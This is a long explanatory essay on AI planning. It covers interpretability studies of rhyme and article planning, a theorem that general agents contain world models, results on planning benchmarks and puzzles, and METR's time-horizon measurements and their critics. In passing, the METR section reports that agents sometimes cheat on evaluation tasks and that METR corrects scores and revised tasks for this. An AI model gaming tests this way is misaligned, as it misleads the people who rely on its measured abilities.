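Language models are a better test of general planning, because they deal with almost every subject. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. After a first line about seeing a carrot and having to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line. When they changed that representation, the model wrote a different line leading to a different rhyme.

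Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, build on this finding to define planning by two requirements. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" may well represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning.

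Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, all of them public. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. The middle sizes did better, but only the largest used "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article, where a feature is a part of the internal state that stands for one concept. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' errors. This is planning in a literal sense, but only one or two words ahead.

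The results for rhyming couplets were different. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme. When the researchers altered the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the rest of the second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original second line had. The model typically prepared little for the rhyme when it began the second line, and retrieved the rhyming sound only near the end. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that both kinds of planning improve with model size, that forward planning improves sooner than backward planning, and that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest model they examined.

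A second 2026 study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui), complicates the connection with size. It compared more than ten models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the largest with 70 billion weights. In all three families, probes found more information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, with 27 billion weights, this shifted the output to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In every other model, including the much larger Llama, the swap had almost no effect, and the model still used the last word of the first line instead.

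The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 48% and 78%. Ma and Rui tested where a model stores the rhyme, not whether it builds the line to suit the last word. A model might build the line that way while still reading the rhyme from the earlier word. But their results show that information can be present in a network without affecting what it writes, so a successful probe is weak evidence of planning until someone alters the state and sees the output change. The results also suggest that a model's training and design matter as well as its size.

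The evidence from language models is broader than the evidence from games, but the planning it shows is more modest. Hanna and Ameisen describe it as piecemeal. The models they studied had separate mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and seemed to acquire them first where planning was most useful for predicting text. They suggest that the usual pre-training does little to encourage planning, because the model is given the correct next word whatever it predicted. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may encourage it more.

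None of these experiments measures the limit of what a language model can plan when it writes out its steps. A model that never prepares a rhyme could still draft a project schedule, find a clash and revise the schedule, with the plan held in the text. Planning in writing is more relevant than internal planning to work that lasts hours or weeks.

### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

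A planner needs some knowledge of how its surroundings work to predict the consequences of an action. AI researchers call this knowledge a world model, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term also covers video generators and learned simulators. Some researchers have hoped to do without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from acting and reacting without an internal copy of it.

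Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this cannot work for an agent that reliably achieves many different goals of several steps. A world model here is a table of probabilities that gives, for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state. The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent has a bounded failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

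The proof gives the agent choices that reveal the probabilities. Suppose a delivery van can try a narrow street that is clear 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the van's behaviour. The observer tells the van to try the street 100 times and lets it aim to get through either at most r times or more than r times. The van's first action shows which outcome it is pursuing. If r is 20, a competent van aims for more than 20, and if r is 95, it aims for at most 95. As the observer raises r, the van switches at about 70, which reveals the probability. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can recover the whole table of probabilities without looking inside the agent.

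For an imperfect agent the switch is less precise, so the estimate has a margin of error. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value for goals of 101 steps, and within 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that is competent at longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any such model, even if it performs perfectly. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions.

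*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. Its result covers agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and environments that the agent can only partly observe. The result requires competence at a smaller set of goals than before.

The theorem applies to any domain that fits its assumptions, so it is far more general than the studies of chess and Sokoban. But it concerns knowledge, not planning. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy it, though nobody would say that the table plans. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. They also don't show that any current language model is competent enough for the theorem to apply.

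The theorem by Richens and colleagues can support either side of the argument about organisations. If training produces agents that succeed at long and varied goals, those agents must have learned a good deal about how their world works, and this knowledge could help them with goals they never practised. But an agent can be reliable over many steps only where it can learn what its actions lead to. A warehouse may come close to the theorem's assumptions, while a market in which competitors respond to every move does not. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints to be even stronger in such realistic settings. An agent in a market would have to keep learning as it went, and could learn only as fast as customers and competitors reacted.

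## How language models do on planning tests

Planning researchers have compared their programs on shared problems since the 1990s, so when language models became popular, they already had puzzles, automatic checkers and other programs to compare the models with. Early language models did very badly on these problems. The best recent ones solve about as many hard problems as the programs that won the 2023 planning competition, though several reasoning models from 2025 failed at puzzles that people find trivial.

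### The case that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam, computer scientists at Arizona State University, led an influential group of sceptics. They objected that most of the evidence for planning in language models came from everyday tasks, such as organising a wedding or a meal. Readers tend to accept such a plan if it sounds sensible, and the model may have seen thousands like it in training. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) instead proposed problems with exact rules, so that a program could generate many of them and check the answers.

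Most of their results come from Blocksworld, an old test problem in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one PlanBench problem, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: lift off the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table first, so its plan had six actions. The plan still counted as correct because this test required only a valid plan.

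The researchers also wrote versions that rename everything. "Mystery" Blocksworld uses misleading words, so picking up a block might be called "attack". Another version uses random strings of characters. The prompt still states all the rules, so the problem is logically the same. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, solves it just as easily, but a system that relies on remembered text about blocks can use much less of what it remembers.

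*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested each model on 600 problems with three to five blocks. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems, 4.3% of those with misleading names and 2% of those with random names. GPT-3 solved 1% of the ordinary problems, and about 20% after further training on 1,000 solved problems. Human volunteers did substantially better than any of the models. An older model failed on some problems it had previously solved when the researchers changed only the example in the prompt. They concluded that the models relied mainly on pattern matching.

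In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) found a clear case of this dependence on words in a language model they had trained to plan. It solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems. Its answers used the actions of ordinary Blocksworld instead of the new names, even when the researchers gave it the correct first step.

Kambhampati's group argued that language models fail these tests because they can't search. Finding a plan usually means trying a sequence of actions, noticing a dead end and going back. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that the model suggest plans and a separate program check them against the rules. The 2023 experiments had already shown that even faulty suggestions were useful, since a classical planner needed fewer search steps to repair a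 language model's faulty plan than to start from an empty or random one.

These experiments showed that models up to GPT-4 could not reliably plan from stated rules, even with five blocks, and that familiar words accounted for much of their success. They did not show that every later language model would have the same limits. The explanation about search also became weaker once models began to write long chains of thought, because a model can write out a sequence of actions, find the error and start again.

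The first large improvement came with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the sceptics Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery version. It was still slower and less reliable than older methods. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the same group found that o1 solved 37.3% of the problems with random names when given no example, and took 111 seconds on average. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

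In early 2025, Goebel and Zips found similar results in a wider comparison, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, which tested nine language models on 93 problems in five domains. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward failed on only two. The models did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, but badly at tending a bar and tidying a house, where a robot has few hands and objects block one another.

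### A test against specialised planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems need at most 16 steps, whereas theirs have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

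Each model received the rules and the task in the competition's formal notation, with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A separate validation program checked every plan. The researchers gave the same tasks to three classical planners, including two winners of the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

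Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and the other two planners solved 227 and 204. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain they solved.

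| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
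| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver parcels with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is narrow. It solved four more Transport tasks after the renaming, which can hardly have helped, so chance alone probably shifts the scores by several tasks. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern many times, as in Spanner and Childsnack, and much worse in Rovers and Sokoban.

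Improvement between generations was much larger than these differences. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none after the renaming. GPT-5 solved 205 and produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of the lift tasks.

Random names don't hide a problem completely, because a model may recognise Sokoban from the structure of its rules. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought on the renamed tasks and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further in the domains it did not identify. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. Simple recall of known domains is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score,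 although a model could still use a familiar pattern without naming it.

The researchers accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which is reliable but wastes moves. Classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan. They also need far less computing power, typically running for seconds on one ordinary processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the study, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A delivery firm with a well-defined routing problem would still do better with a classical planner.

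### Failures on simple puzzles

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one player, one box and one target. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction until the box reaches the target. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, 32 times at each length. Performance declined steadily once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and in long corridors the models failed almost completely.

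Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to counting. The prompt draws the corridor in text characters, and the model has to count its squares. If the model makes a mistake with probability p at each square, its chance of getting through ℓ squares is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. When p is 2%, that chance is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. The models also got stuck repeating the same step until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

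Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped less than one might expect. The model only had to describe the map in formal notation for the planner, but its descriptions often did not match the map, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models may have architectural limits that more computation at run time cannot overcome. They also describe the corridor test as mainly a sanity check and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to richer planning.

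Apple researchers had drawn a similar conclusion in a widely reported paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually larger. Accuracy eventually fell to almost zero on all four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but reasoning models began to fail at around eight discs, which takes 255. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers suggested that such models might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

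*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the experiments partly measured how much a model would write. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for at most 12 or 13 discs. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it.

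Lawsen also found a clear mistake in Apple's River Crossing test. In this puzzle, actors and their talent agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the researchers still counted it as a failure when models didn't solve it.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles and all towers of more than 12 discs. They replied that the length limit could not explain the remaining failures, because with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Two other studies support this. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the token limit, so the limit was not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025),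 Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently at around eight discs. Two copies taking turns did even worse, and often moved discs back and forth endlessly.

Results differed on River Crossing, where Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with the small puzzles that use a boat for two, including the three-pair size that the models Apple tested had mostly failed. Their failure therefore reflected those particular models rather than a limit of reasoning models in general.

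### Why these results can all be correct

DeepSeek R1 was tested in Apple's experiments, in SokoBench and on the competition tasks. It solved fewer of the competition tasks than any of the three classical planners. Neither Apple nor the SokoBench team reported results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their findings don't contradict its score.

The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, and the hard part is applying it hundreds of times without a mistake, which is why letting several copies of a model vote on each move can help. In Sokoban the hard part is usually finding the right moves, so a model might be good at either puzzle and bad at the other.

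The form of the question also affects how often a model makes mistakes. The competition notation lists every object and relation by name, while the corridor is a drawing in which the model must count. GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps shows how large the effect can be, since at one mistake per thousand steps it would have had only an 18% chance of finishing without a mistake. A model's error rate in corridors therefore does little to predict its error rate elsewhere.

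All these tests of unaided planning also withheld tools. Shojaee and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a mathematics exam, which tests whether the student understands integration, not whether software can do it. That is reasonable if the question is what a network can work out by itself. But a company that employs an agent will let it write programs and call a classical planner, so performance with tools matters more when comparing agents with organisations. SokoBench gives reason for caution even about agents with tools, because a planner can't help an agent that misdescribes the problem.

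### When the agent must discover the rules

In every test described so far, the prompt states what each action does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on grids of coloured cells, and the agent isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to try actions, see what changes, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games, and the score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with them, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

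The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, 0.50%, when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. This rapid rise makes it hard to argue that neural networks can plan only when told the rules.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. An agent that explores a game builds up a long record of what it has tried, and it plays worse if it loses the important parts. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models,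 but the higher one is a better guide to what the model can do with software designed for it. The gap suggests that much of the model's remaining difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned.

### What a formal test leaves out

In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues divided planning into two jobs: finding out which actions are available and what they do, and putting those actions in an order that works. They thought language models were good at the first job, because of their broad knowledge, and bad at the second. The competition results have weakened the second claim. But a formal test also supplies the goal and other things that nobody supplies in ordinary work.

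Suppose a firm has to move to a new office. A planner can schedule the packing, the vans and the internet connection once somebody has decided what a good move is. The cheapest move may close the firm for three days, while one that loses no working time may cost twice as much, and the staff may disagree about which they want. Even ARC-AGI-3, which hides the goal, has one that its designers fixed in advance and the agent can discover by playing.

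The firm also lacks some of the information it needs. The classical problems in these tests specify the starting situation completely, and every action has a predictable effect. PlanBench includes problems in which something unexpected happens, but the prompt describes the change. The office manager may have to notice for herself that the landlord has stopped answering emails, and decide whether to pay for a second van before she knows if she will need it. The firm's plans are also harder to check. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on simulators that can verify every step, which may not exist in less structured fields.

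The largest difference is in how other people behave. The passengers in the lift problem simply wait on their floors until the lift arrives, whereas the landlord, the removal company and the firm's staff have their own aims and respond to what they learn about the plan. For example, the removal company can raise its price if it finds out that the firm must leave by Friday.

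## How the length of task a model can finish is measured

The argument's second premise is that neural networks can plan longer work as developers scale them up. To test it, researchers need a measure of length that suits many kinds of task. They usually use the time a skilled person needs rather than the number of moves, which the comparison of the Tower of Hanoi with Sokoban showed to be unsuitable. The time-based measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR gives each model a time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

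METR's chart of these horizons is the best-known evidence that AI agents are taking on longer work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks that would take a programmer about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that would take about 12 hours. How much these figures show about work that takes a week or a year depends on how METR calculates them.

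### Timing people and running agents

METR introduced its original set of 170 tasks in March 2025. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Nathan Witkin, 66 of them are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between about a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score every answer.

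Each task has to be one connected piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. Steven Byrnes similarly distinguished designing a lidar from summarising a very long book. The horizon therefore measures work that an organisation can't simply divide among its staff.

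METR measures how long each task is by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

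METR then connects the model to a scaffold and tries it on a small practice set to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. On the main set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. METR searches the attempts for cheating and corrects the scores where necessary.

The result is a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate for the agent. Agents complete most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR summarises the list by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as the tasks get longer:

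P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h/t)))

Here P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses a logarithm, every doubling of t changes the odds by the same factor, whether from 10 to 20 minutes or from 10 to 20 hours.

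For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 289 minutes on the original tasks, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That gives 3.42b = 1.386, so b is about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 40-hour task (2,400 minutes) is a little over three doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so the formula gives the model about a 22% chance of completing it.

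### What a horizon is not

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A long run doesn't imply a long horizon either, because an agent might run all night without finishing anything.

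A model may complete some tasks of about the length of its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for an employer than random failure would be, if the employer can find out which jobs the agent handles.

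The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, though that is the most common misreading of it. The article reports that company heads have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR says an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not do every job. The people it times are new to each project, so their eight hours are closer to a freelancer's first day than to a day's work by an employee who knows the code. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same agent might manage a day's work in one field and less than a minute's in another.

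### Two curves for long work

The 22% for a 40-hour task depends on METR's choice of curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A task twice as long as the horizon takes two half-lives, so the agent completes it 25% of the time. The idea is that a mistake at any step is enough to spoil the whole task, which Monti and colleagues also applied to long Sokoban corridors.

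The table applies both formulas to Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Length of task in human time | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The two curves are built to agree at 289 minutes and are not far apart at eight hours, but at 40 hours they differ by a factor of about 70. A firm that gave agents many 40-hour jobs would get a finished result from about one attempt in five on METR's curve, and from about one in 300 on Ord's. For short tasks, Ord's curve gives the higher success rate. It puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, while METR's puts it at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one,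 and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 27-minute figure can't show which curve is right, because METR read it off its own fitted curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. It found the method useful for ranking models, but warns that the horizons depend on which problems and human times are used.

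GPT-5's record on tasks that take people about two hours is better evidence. If GPT-5 were equally likely to fail at each of these tasks, it would have succeeded at all six attempts on only about one task in 64. It did so on about one in three. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for GPT-5, so Ord's formula with a single half-life can't describe them all.

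A constant failure rate could still describe each task separately. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would be 80% at about 42 minutes, 50% at about four hours and 25% at 40 hours. These figures look much like METR's for Opus 4.5, although the agent fails at a constant rate on every task. Its successes at 40 hours would all come from the second group of tasks, because it would have practically no chance on the first. A manager with a week-long project would need to know which group it belonged to, and could not learn that from the horizon.

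When METR measured Opus 4.5, it had little evidence for either curve at 40 hours. The longest HCAST tasks take about 30 hours, and only 14 tasks in the whole set took eight hours or more, so the forecast for long tasks came mainly from the formula.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could cheat easily. The revised set has 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on this set, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

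| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

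The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals for the best models. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks to 2.3 times on the revised ones. The scaffold also affects the measured horizon somewhat. METR changed its testing software when it revised the tasks, and GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. For most of the models METR compared, the difference was small enough to be chance.

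The growth is easier to describe as a doubling time, the time it takes for the best horizon to double.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth in a year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR originally announced the figure of 196 days, or about seven months. It stayed the same after the revision partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, the revision made progress look faster because it lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. The interval for the period since 2023 is 107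 to 161 days on the revised tasks, which overlaps with the interval on the original tasks. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which comes from the shortest period and should count for least.

All these doubling times assume exponential growth. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It also rejects an S-shaped trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But an S-shaped trend looks exponential in its early part, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the data would greatly change the estimate of where it levels off. The fit is therefore good evidence of exponential growth in the years it covers, but doesn't show how long that growth will last.

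By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical accident.

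In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so those in the table above are slightly too high. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

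### The longer tasks of November 2026

The obvious remedy was to find longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that the group needed new ones. METR published the results of its next revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

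The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. It also includes more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information, which reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

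These figures are second-hand and rounded but plausible, though "about a work week" could have as wide a range as the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6. A doubling every 3.6 months is growth of about ten times a year. That is between the rates METR found in January for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, and much faster than the original chart's doubling every seven months. Both news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that was the pace of the more recent models. On the reported figures, the horizon has kept growing at about its recent rate and has not clearly sped up.

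Early in the year, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median guess was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, roughly a work week. She revised her view within weeks, when the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that she didn't take that figure literally, but the title indicates that she thought her forecast was too low. Her forecast concerned METR's earlier tasks, however, and a model may well have a different horizon on the new ones.

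### How reliable the human times are

Every horizon depends on METR's human completion times, which are the weakest part of the data for long tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates. The best models of 2026 succeed at some tasks of this length and fail at others, so errors in the estimates could change the latest horizons without changing the older ones. The lengths of the far longer November tasks are also estimates, at least in part.

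Witkin objects to the measured times as well. METR recruited its testers mainly through the professional contacts of its own staff. It used 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in the original set, about three per task, and some people did several tasks. Witkin argues that nobody can draw conclusions about software engineers in general from so few people in one social network. He also finds it bizarre to pay testers by the hour in an experiment about speed, since they earn more if they take longer.

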